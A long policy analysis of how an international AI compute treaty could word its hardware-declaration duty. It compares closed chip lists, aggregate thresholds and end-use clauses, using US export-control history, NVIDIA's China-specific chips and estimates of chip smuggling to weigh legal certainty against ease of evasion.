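An end-use clause could avoid counting by covering any hardware that an operator uses for a stated purpose, such as training AI models or running advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both uses as reasons for the November 2026 rule, since either could support work on weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. However, the rule's licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered, not on either use.

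Training is the easier of the two to define. The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. This covers the first large run that creates a model and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular task. It leaves out methods that don't change the parameters, such as writing better instructions for the model.

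This definition has no minimum size. A student who fine-tunes a small model on a gaming card is doing a training run, so an end-use clause that referred only to training would require a state to declare the student's computer. Drafters could add a limit, such as the 10^22 operations above which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Both sides would then have to count operations. The draft treaty uses either the number of 16-bit equivalents or the actual number performed, whichever is higher. A run of 10^22 8-bit operations equals only half as many 16-bit operations, so taking the higher figure prevents a developer from halving its total by switching formats.

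But the size of a run depends on how the developer uses the hardware. A cluster that stopped after 9 × 10^21 operations on one model would remain outside the duty. If the developer found the result promising and continued for a few more days, the cluster would become declarable. A treaty could avoid some of these surprises by referring to planned runs, but the verifier would then have to judge the developer's plans.

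Some methods also make it hard to separate training a model from running it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the parameters. Producing the answers can take much of the computing power. If the developer produces them in one building and adjusts the parameters in another, the hardware in the first building only runs a model, even though that work is part of training. The draft treaty includes reinforcement learning in its definition but doesn't mention this arrangement. A similar problem arises when a developer uses one model to write training text for another.

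Running advanced models is a wider trigger, and its reach depends almost entirely on how "advanced" is defined. An advanced model could be defined by the computation used to train it. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, so both would be advanced if the limit were 10^24. Anyone can download either model, and gpt-oss-120B can run on a single H100. A state would therefore have to declare a university with one H100 while the university ran gpt-oss-120B, but not after it switched to a model below the limit.

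The proposed agreement is meant to preserve access to existing AI services, so it does not need to treat every machine that runs a model as a concern. A treaty meant to limit military use of AI might need to, because a state that already has a capable model needs computing power mainly to run it. The choice of trigger therefore depends on what the parties fear. A clause that refers only to training would miss a very large cluster that runs thousands of copies of a finished model.

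### The US guidance of May 2025

Before section 744.24, the US government had tried to regulate rented chips according to their use. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in a policy statement that existing catch-all controls might require a licence when a company supplied advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider would use them to train AI models for a company based in China or another embargoed country. The warning also covered cases where the chips' use changed after delivery, and where US citizens or companies helped with such training.

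Training triggered the licence requirement only if a company knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. A server company would have had to know what the cloud provider's customer was doing with the chips, where that customer was based, and who would eventually use the model and for what purpose. Even the developer may not know who will use the model or why, since a general-purpose language model can help to plan a holiday or analyse intercepted messages.

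Eighteen months later, the bureau adopted a rule that an operator can apply by checking a list of customers and doing a calculation. This suggests that officials found a test based on purpose hard to apply, but other explanations are possible. The 2025 statement interpreted existing controls, and the bureau could not have added a numerical threshold without writing a new rule. The statement also concerned particular dangerous uses, while section 744.24 restricts a class of customers whatever they plan to do, apart from the recommender exemption.

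### Mixed and changing uses

Large clusters rarely have only one purpose. An operator with 1,000 H100s might run a chatbot during the day, when demand is high, and train new models at night, with training taking 40% of the chips' time over a year.

An end-use clause could copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's phrase and cover hardware used "in part" for training. Any cluster used partly for training would then be declarable in full, even if it spent only one afternoon a year on fine-tuning. Since many operators do at least some training, the clause would cover much of the AI hardware in the country.

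A clause limited to hardware used mainly for training would be too narrow. It would exclude the cluster, because training takes less than half of the cluster's time. Yet if the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, they could do about 5 × 10^24 training operations in a year. That is five times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, and somewhat more than their estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

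A third version would require a declaration when the operator had used more than a set number of operations for training in the past year. This fits the concern best, but it depends on detailed records of what ran on each chip, which the operator would produce and could edit. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may have no such records, because the customer usually chooses the software.

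If states report how they are using their hardware on a fixed date, as they do under the Additional Protocol for some activities, an operator could train from January to April and switch to other work in May. A catch-all clause would therefore have to cover any use since the last declaration. It would also have to cover intended use, because otherwise a new cluster could complete a large run before its first report was due. Section 744.24 avoids this problem by requiring a licence before the change. A treaty could require notice in the same way, but an operator who switches between training and other work every night would then have to send notices every day.

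### Why the hardware does not reveal its purpose

Training a model and running it both consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the same accelerators can do either job. In training, the chips must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes extra memory, and share the results with one another, which takes a fast network. A very fast network between servers is therefore a hint that the owner intended to train models. But an operator may want the same network to spread a large model across many chips and answer users more quickly, and scientists need fast networks to simulate the weather or nuclear weapons.

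An inspector visiting a data centre could count the servers, read their labels and calculate the total TPP, but could not tell from this what the machines had been used for. Scher and colleagues say the first step in monitoring chips is to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. They think inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, probably until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves.

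Under an end-use clause, a state has to declare chips only if they are being used for something declarable, but the verifier can't find out how they are being used until it has access to them. A state that wrongly left out a training cluster would also have withheld the address inspectors needed to discover the mistake. Under an aggregate clause, the state would have to give the address whatever the chips were doing, and any dispute about their purpose could take place once inspectors were on site.

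## Which gives declaring states more legal certainty?

For a state that must declare AI hardware, legal certainty means knowing before the deadline what to include, and being able to turn that duty into national law that specifies what companies must report. It also means that if something is missing from the declaration, the state and the verifier can tell an honest omission from a breach.

A list of technical thresholds does best on the first two, and a carefully drafted aggregate clause comes close. An end-use clause does badly on both. None of the wordings helps much with the third, because a text can establish that something is missing but not why.

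### The case for a closed list

The argument for a list has four premises:

1. A state can meet a duty reliably only if it can work out in advance what the duty covers.
2. A closed list settles this in advance, while a catch-all clause leaves part of it for others to decide later.
3. Most AI chips belong to companies, and a state can fairly punish a company for failing to report them only if the law was clear beforehand.
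4. Whoever decides later what a vague duty covers can be strict with rivals and lenient with allies.

The first two premises draw on a distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Under the standard, nobody knows for certain what counts as excessive until a court decides after the drive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because each person and each court has to work out what they require. He also argued that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

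Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technical annex takes negotiators 3,000 working days longer to write than a general clause, but that classifying a data centre takes one day under the annex and four under the clause. The annex saves three days per data centre, so it makes up the extra drafting time after 1,000 of them. AI hardware is well suited to a rule because many data centres use the same few chip models, and a decision about one H100 applies to all of them. Knowing what one cluster is for doesn't help officials much with the next. But chips change quickly, and if the annex needs rewriting every two years, negotiators will have to repeat much of the initial work.

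The third premise rests on a widely accepted principle of criminal law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars convictions for acts that were not crimes when people committed them, and US courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand. If a government copied an end-use clause into its criminal law, its courts might refuse to convict companies under it. The government would then lose its main way of making companies report, but it would still have to make the declaration.

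The principle protects companies much more than states. In international law, a state can generally breach a treaty even if it misunderstood what the treaty required. Suppose a treaty covers hardware "intended for training", and a ministry takes this to mean hardware used mainly for training. A company that uses its chips for training 40% of the time follows the national law and reports nothing. If the verifier thinks any training counts, the state is in breach even though the company and the ministry both followed the law as they understood it.

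Bauer and colleagues report that several EU companies complained about similar differences between countries, blaming uneven use of the EU's catch-all clause for "legal uncertainty" and distorted competition. The cited complaints came from staff at three chemical companies, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The fear of selective enforcement is stronger between states than within them, because the other parties to a treaty often decide how to respond to a suspected breach. A recent example comes from US policy rather than a treaty. In its November 2026 rule on data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Commerce Department would watch for "countries that tolerate evasion". Those countries could face measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status under US export controls. The rule's summary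 gives no test for when a country tolerates evasion, so a government can't tell from the summary how closely it must police its data centres to avoid these measures.

### What the case leaves out

The argument is strongest against end-use clauses and weaker against catch-alls in general, because a catch-all can be a rule and a list can contain standards. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates a law's precision from when officials settle its content. Whether the law covers unlisted items is a third matter, and the table shows how it can vary independently of when that content is settled.

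| | Content settled in advance | Content partly settled later |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | "The Nvidia H200 and its equivalents" |
| Catch-all | Any group of chips at one address with a combined TPP above 250,000, counting every chip of 1,000 or more | Any hardware that may be intended for advanced AI |

Even precise entries need interpretation. Bauer and colleagues found that companies in several industries had trouble working out whether their products were on a control list. An aerospace company called the number of classification requests from its partners, suppliers and customers "overwhelming". Some authorities, especially in smaller EU states, lacked the staff or expertise to answer such requests quickly or accurately. Cryptography was particularly difficult because few officials understood it well enough to spot a mistake. A small state without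 a chip industry could have the same trouble with an AI list, for example when deciding which dies count towards performance density.

Questions about a chip's technical specifications are usually easier to settle than questions about its purpose. An engineer can measure a die or test a chip's speed, and the result applies to every chip of that model in every country. A state can also ask about a chip model without revealing where its chips are or what they are used for.

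An aggregate clause can be equally definite if it specifies what to add up. The unclear part is usually which chips to count together, as with the "linked data centers" in the November rule. Drafters can reduce this problem by using a unit already found in company records. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US published in January 2025 and never enforced, included an exception for small shipments. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it, exporters could send each final recipient chips with a total TPP of up to 26,900,000 per calendar year, or about 1,698 H100s. The recipient and the year were both fixed, so nobody had to decide whether two buildings formed one cluster. A treaty could count all the chips at one address or under one registered owner. This would make the duty clearer, but also easier to evade by splitting a cluster between addresses or owners.

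Precise wording also does less to prevent selective enforcement than the fourth premise suggests. The duty to declare nuclear material is fairly clear, yet the IAEA's Board has treated failures to meet it differently. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. The following year, it found Iran in non-compliance for failures that included undeclared enrichment and plutonium work. The difference may have been justified, since Iran's activities were larger and it had concealed them more extensively, but the Board had to use its own judgement to decide that because a list of materials could not settle it.

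Parties can also write the list selectively, by choosing thresholds that cover a rival's chips but not their own. A state can at least see this beforehand and can refuse to sign.

### The licence dispute of May 2026

Two disputes about US chip controls in 2026 show how uncertainty can arise even when everyone agrees which chips are on the list.

The first was about the November 2023 licence requirement for sending advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a section setting out its new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the bureau announced it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, this left companies unsure whether the older requirement had also been suspended.

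Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia bought advanced chips during this period, sometimes on the assumption that US controls did not apply. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance stating that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's additions had not affected the earlier requirement.

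Officials in the same administration disagreed that week over whether their policy had accidentally left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms without licences, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times. China's commerce ministry accused the US of abusing export controls. But Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, found that trade lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

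The bureau probably had the better legal argument, since it had announced only that it would not enforce the new requirements. That would not have helped an exporter much in late 2025, because the old requirement was in a section that the government had largely stopped enforcing. The bureau took a year to clarify this, and Tech Times reports that companies could now be liable for sales as far back as November 2023.

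In June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified in a few lines that the guidance covered the listed chips and computers as well as related equipment containing those chips. This question took 17 days to resolve, compared with a year for the question about suspension.

The May dispute is weak evidence for either lists or catch-alls, because the uncertainty was about which rules were in force. The chips were on a list with numerical thresholds, and the test of where a company's parent has its headquarters is also fairly definite. A treaty could have the same problem if its parties replaced an annex and then suspended the replacement, so it should specify which version applies during the suspension.

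### Rented chips before November 2026

The second dispute was about data centres that had rented chips to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster write that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier deployments.

There is good reason to think that renting out computing power was generally lawful. The law firm Wiley takes this view in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, based on the bureau's 2009 advisory opinion that export controls did not cover such services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a widely perceived gap in the bureau's powers, which helped persuade the House of Representatives to pass a bill to close it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole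 China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman said China had been exploiting export control loopholes "for years". If he was right that these were loopholes, at least some of the conduct was probably legal.

The bureau's own descriptions are less clear. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the old ones did not go as far. But in its press release, the bureau also describes the new control as a way to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions".

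Part of the difficulty may be the wording of the older requirement, which applies to chips that are "for" companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips and rents them all to a Chinese developer under a contract signed before delivery, the chips are arguably for the developer. If the company finds that customer a year later, the chips were probably not for the developer when it bought them. The advisory opinion concerned the service of providing computing power, so it may not have settled whether the original chip shipment needed a licence.

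This dispute shows an advantage of lists. When treaty parties add an entry to a list, everyone can see that the duty has changed and when the change takes effect. But when they interpret a general clause, they usually claim to be explaining what it has always meant. A declaration that seemed complete when the state submitted it can then become incomplete without any change to the treaty or the hardware. Drafters could prevent this by stating that new interpretations apply only to future declarations.

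### Remedies for states and for companies

Several legal tools can reduce the remaining uncertainty. A company benefits from a tool that limits what its national regulator can do, but a state benefits only if the tool also limits what the verifier and the other parties can do. Many ideas from export control would therefore need changes before they could help a state.

| Remedy | What a company gains | What a state gains |
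|---|---|---|
| Ruling by a national authority | Some protection from its own regulator | Little, since the verifier may disagree |
| Ruling by the verifier | Clearer national rules, if the ministry passes the ruling on | Knows what to declare, if the ruling is binding |
| Safe harbour in national law | Knows what it can do without penalty | Nothing, unless the treaty has the same limit |
| Correction period in the treaty | Nothing, unless national law has one too | Can fix a mistake before it counts as a breach |
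| Good-faith standard in the treaty | Little | Some protection for honest mistakes |
| "Reasonable effort" duty | Nothing | Less responsibility for what companies hide |

**Advisory rulings.** A company can ask the US bureau to classify up to six products in one submission. Britain closed a similar service in June 2014 because of staff workload after a new computer system was introduced. An industry representative told Bauer and colleagues that many firms then had to classify their own products or pay for expensive consultants. A verifier that offered rulings would therefore need enough staff to keep up with new chips.

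For states, the rulings would have to come from the verifier and bind the other parties. Publishing them would also discourage selective enforcement, because a state could cite the answer another state received. Rulings work best for questions about chip models. To get a ruling on what a cluster is for, a state would have to describe the cluster, which would disclose much of what a declaration contains.

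A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which the authorities agree not to treat conduct as a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security created one in a January 2025 rule, after companies asked for more procedures for checking chip orders. The rule presumes that an advanced chip is on the control list, but a manufacturer can overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the chip has few enough transistors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the limit under one option reaches 40 billion transistors for exports completed in 2029 or later, which gives manufacturers a known limit to plan around. But Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule narrowed the options, depending on where the chip's designer has its headquarters, so a safe harbour may not last as long as the plans that companies base on it.

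The May 2026 guidance offers weaker protection. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance does not, "until further notice", require data centres to stop using chips they may have received without the necessary licence. This applies only to genuine operators who otherwise follow the rules. The guidance also refers companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, so an operator that keeps using its chips may still worry about how it acquired them.

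Giving a company certainty can create a new duty for its government. In 2024, the US set up a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that American exporters could supply them without a separate licence for each sale. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". The data centre would then have a predictable supply of chips, but its government would have made a promise with no obvious limit.

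The November 2026 rule gives shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day grace period and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Those 90 days end on 17 February 2027, only 29 days after the deadline for comments on the rule. Operators may therefore need a licence before the bureau has answered their questions about how to add up linked sites.

A treaty could let a state correct its declaration within a fixed period without a finding of breach. This would make the consequences of a mistake less serious, though it would not make the duty any clearer. The treaty could limit this protection to corrections made before the verifier asked about the missing hardware, so that states would not wait to be caught. A state that learned of its error from the verifier would have to rely on having acted in good faith.

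The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. An AI agreement could also provide that an honest, reasonable mistake is not a breach. But someone would have to judge the state's honesty, and the other parties might believe an ally more readily than a rival. The agreement could reduce this risk by naming evidence that counts in a state's favour, such as a record that it consulted the verifier beforehand or applied the same interpretation to all its companies.

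A duty modelled on the Additional Protocol's "every reasonable effort" could protect a state whose companies hide chips from it. The phrase is itself open to interpretation, so states would want to know how much effort is enough. An AI treaty could include a short list of required steps, such as making companies register their chips, comparing the register with import records, and penalising false reports. A state that took all of them would meet its duty even if its declaration proved incomplete.

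## Which is easier to evade?

A state can keep computing power out of its declaration through lawful avoidance or concealment. Lawful avoidance means arranging for hardware to fall outside the wording, for example by buying chips just below a threshold. Concealment means hiding hardware that the wording plainly covers. Better drafting can prevent only avoidance, because even a clause that covered every chip, and so made a secret warehouse a violation, wouldn't help anyone find the warehouse.

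A closed list is the easiest wording to avoid lawfully, and an end-use clause is the easiest to defeat with a false statement. An aggregate clause that counts unlisted chips is harder to evade in either way, provided it has sound rules about which chips to count together. The evidence is strongest for lists, because the US has had one for AI chips since 2022 and NVIDIA has designed several products around it. For the other two wordings, the evidence comes mostly from newer rules, draft texts and legal advice.

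### Three chips built to fit the list

On 7 October 2022, the US released the first version of entry 3A090, which covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) gives these as a processing performance of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Processing performance is almost the same measure as today's TPP, and interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 was covered because it has a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

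NVIDIA replaced the A100 and H100 in China with the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnects. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second for both replacements. Processing speed seems to have stayed the same, which would give the H800 a TPP of 15,840, more than three times the limit. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time the rule came out, and the H800 followed in March 2023.

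CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these chips as legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed they could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

The bureau revised the list on 17 October 2023 and dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to be covered. Officials also worried that buyers would combine larger numbers of weaker chips. CSET explains that simply lowering the threshold to 1,600 would have covered old data-centre chips and gaming cards that the government didn't want to control, so the bureau added performance density and the data-centre test. The bureau described the density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

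The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told NVIDIA to stop exporting the H800 immediately. Advance warning gives buyers time to stock up. In the Federal Register, the bureau had defended the speed of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components for supercomputers.

By November 2023, NVIDIA had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The newsletter SemiAnalysis described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density. With the H20, NVIDIA in effect shifted performance to qualities that the list didn't cover. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's speed. But its interconnect runs at up to 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's speed, because the list no longer covered interconnect speed. It also has very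 fast memory, which the list had never covered. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at running finished models.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect speed (GB per second) | Period outside the controls | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992, if unchanged from the A100 | 400 | October 2022 to October 2023 | About 12 months |
| H800 | 15,840, if unchanged from the H100 | 400 | March to October 2023 | About 7 months |
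| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | November 2023 to April 2025 | About 17 months |

The government closed the H20's gap without changing the list. On 9 April 2025, it told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other embargoed countries, or to companies based there. According to NVIDIA's filing, the requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

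This was a notice trigger, and it covered qualities that the list ignored. It wasn't especially fast, since the H20 had been public for 17 months. It also didn't end the redesigns. By May, according to the Congressional Research Service, NVIDIA was planning another chip for China with a different type of memory. The government then used its discretion to loosen the controls. It approved H20 sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in December it announced that it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

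The list still made avoidance expensive. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which together had the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s, a poor return for training. The list limited the chips' usefulness for running models much less, and running models became more important while the gap was open.

### Splitting a cluster

Redesigning a chip does little to evade an aggregate clause if weaker chips still count toward the total. An operator can instead split up the total by spreading chips across sites, cutting or slowing the links between them, or registering them to different owners.

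The US list already contains a rule against splitting. CSET explains that a maker must calculate TPP and density for a whole circuit board, so it can't escape the thresholds by mounting several weaker chips on one board. The rule covers only individual boards, whereas an aggregate clause has to count the hardware across a whole building or company.

| How the operator splits the total | Rule that joins the parts again | What the rule may still miss |
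|---|---|---|
| Across sites | Count sites with a fast link between them | Sites with slow links |
| Across networks | Count everything at one address | Chips in neighbouring buildings |
| Across owners | Count by site, or by ultimate parent company | Owners with hidden ties |
| In any of these ways | Count chips that work on the same task | Tasks that the verifier can't observe |

Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 250,000 TPP per owner, and a company divides 60 H100s equally among four subsidiaries. Each subsidiary has 237,600 TPP, so none has to declare its chips, even if they all stay in one room. Counting chips by site instead of by owner would prevent this, but the company could then move the four groups to different cities. If the groups worked separately, each would need more than five years to perform 10^24 training operations, and the company would lose most of the benefit of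 a cluster. If they worked together over slow links, a clause that counted all chips used for the same task would cover them, and failing to declare them would be concealment. A good rule for grouping chips therefore makes an operator choose between giving up useful computing power and breaking the rule.

An older US rule gives an idea of how much efficiency a company can lose by splitting its hardware into smaller clusters. The rule restricts the export of many chips, including the H20, for use in a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. By April 2025, three Chinese companies had ordered around 1.3 million. IFP calculated that they would need almost 500 separate clusters to stay below the limit, and thought they were unlikely to do this because large clusters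 are more efficient. It also estimated that Tencent would have taken between four and nine months to train one of its models on a cluster below the limit. This evidence concerns the companies' incentives, not what they built, but it suggests that splitting becomes less attractive as projects get bigger.

Operators sometimes separate their hardware for ordinary reasons. On 19 November 2026, the day the new US rule on data centres took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether the rule might treat those sites as one. The firm also told them to consider separating the computing power that serves customers based in China and the other listed places from the rest. An operator could do this to stay below the threshold or to make its count easier to defend, and two separate halls would look the same to a verifier in either case.

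Ownership is harder to deal with because a company can change it on paper. In November 2020, Huawei, which was on the US Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese consortium. The US didn't list Honor, so Honor could resume partnerships with American firms. A test based on the ultimate parent covers ordinary subsidiaries but not a genuine sale, and it works only if someone can identify the parent. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of NVIDIA's customers in California had Chinese owners. A sale within the US isn't normally an export, so an export rule might not apply even if the seller knew who owned the buyer. In a treaty, the state declaring its hardware would also write the company law that defines an owner, which is a good reason to count hardware by site instead.

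A user can also move the work to chips in another country instead of moving the chips. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on NVIDIA chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. If both countries belonged to a treaty, Malaysia would declare the hardware, and the declaration would be complete even if it left out the Chinese users. If Malaysia stayed outside the treaty, no wording of the treaty would cover its data centres.

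### Relabelling and conversion

An operator can evade an end-use clause by changing only how it describes its work, because the clause sets no technical limit to design around and no total to divide. Sometimes the new description is accurate, as when a building only runs models to produce answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere. Drafters can cover that case by defining training more broadly.

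Catch-all clauses can't correct a false description of how hardware is used. An operator that trains a language model but reports climate research only has to hide the use, which is much easier than hiding a building, a power supply or a purchase. A chip's intended market is also a weak guide to its use. NVIDIA optimised the H20 for running models, but Tencent's published code refers to using H20s in training. The accompanying instructions, however, cover only fine-tuning.

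US officials place little trust in a customer's own account of how it will use chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns data centres that a signed statement about end use may not be enough to overcome other warning signs. Guidance from May 2025 tells exporters to check physical facts, such as whether a data centre has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered, and recommends extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more. The bureau has thus had to add checks on size to make a purpose test work, whereas an aggregate clause would be based on size from the start.

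Penalties can discourage false descriptions, but they often come late. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling its tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. If the parties to a treaty learned of a relabelled cluster after four years, it would be too late to affect the model trained on it.

A state can declare hardware truthfully and convert it afterwards. For example, it could correctly report that a weather service uses 1,000 H100s for forecasting, and the service could start training a model the next day. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations before the next annual declaration, 12 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. With quarterly declarations, the chips could still reach three times that level. Declarations would have to be less than about 29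 days apart to prevent a single banned run, and more frequent for a larger cluster.

If operators had to give notice when they switched hardware to a different use, an unannounced switch would be a breach, but an easy one to commit, because the operator would only need to load different software. Under a closed list or an aggregate clause, the switch would not affect the declaration.

### Listed chips disappear too

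The gaps in the US list attracted much attention, but buyers have also obtained many chips that the list plainly covers. Some concealment began at the factory. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rented, a practice that was generally legal at the time.

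Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first estimated how many chips had been diverted from legitimate supply chains. The researchers added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected cases. Their median assumption, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that investigators and reporters had detected a quarter of the total. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

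The second was resale. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who didn't use dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. For most of the period, the assumed sales per dealer ranged from about 200 chips to 12,000, so this estimate is very uncertain as well.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported 50,000 more chips than NVIDIA counted at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips never went to China, the first method's starting figure falls by more than a third.

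The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI took several of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, so its estimate is not fully independent confirmation.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs agencies can also disagree about a shipment's origin or category. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only cases documented in trade and procurement records. It found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years, and 56 restricted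 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. It considers these figures almost certainly too low. They are far smaller than the estimates, and most of the difference depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be a serious failure for a declaration. The smuggled chips include H100s and B200s, which are far above every threshold in 3A090, so clearer wording would have made no difference. The US has responded partly by extending its controls to more countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a higher risk of diversion there.

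Smuggling chips past an export control is different from hiding them from a treaty verifier. The smugglers had to deceive American suppliers and officials, but selling the chips inside China is legal, and some dealers advertise them. Under a treaty, China would have to declare those chips however they had arrived. Its government could find many of them by asking the dealers, or make the dealers keep quiet if it wanted to hide them. The estimates show that hundreds of thousands of chips can probably change hands without a reliable record, but not how often a state would conceal its own.

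Closing lawful gaps can also increase concealment. Epoch AI notes that the H20 licence requirement gave buyers more reason to smuggle, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally in the following three months. The requirement probably wasn't the only cause, since the most popular model was the B200, which had never been legal to sell there. Lowering the threshold similarly leaves less room for avoidance but covers more sites that are small enough to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden facilities is the first part of verification to become intractable as the threshold falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

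### Would a state gain from lawful avoidance?

NVIDIA gained from each redesign because it could sell the chip until the government changed the rules, and because complying with the wording protected it from punishment. Complying with the wording of a treaty protects a state less. A state signs mainly to obtain restraint from the other parties, and they can suspend their own obligations or withdraw if they stop trusting it. They may not care whether 100,000 powerful chips are missing from a declaration because of a lie or because each chip falls slightly below a threshold, since either way the state has computing power they didn't expect.

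Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values some extra computing power at 10 units and the other parties' continued restraint at 100. Avoidance is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing that restraint by less than ten percentage points. A state that benefits a lot from the treaty should therefore be more cautious than a chip company, and might even declare unlisted hardware voluntarily to avoid suspicion.

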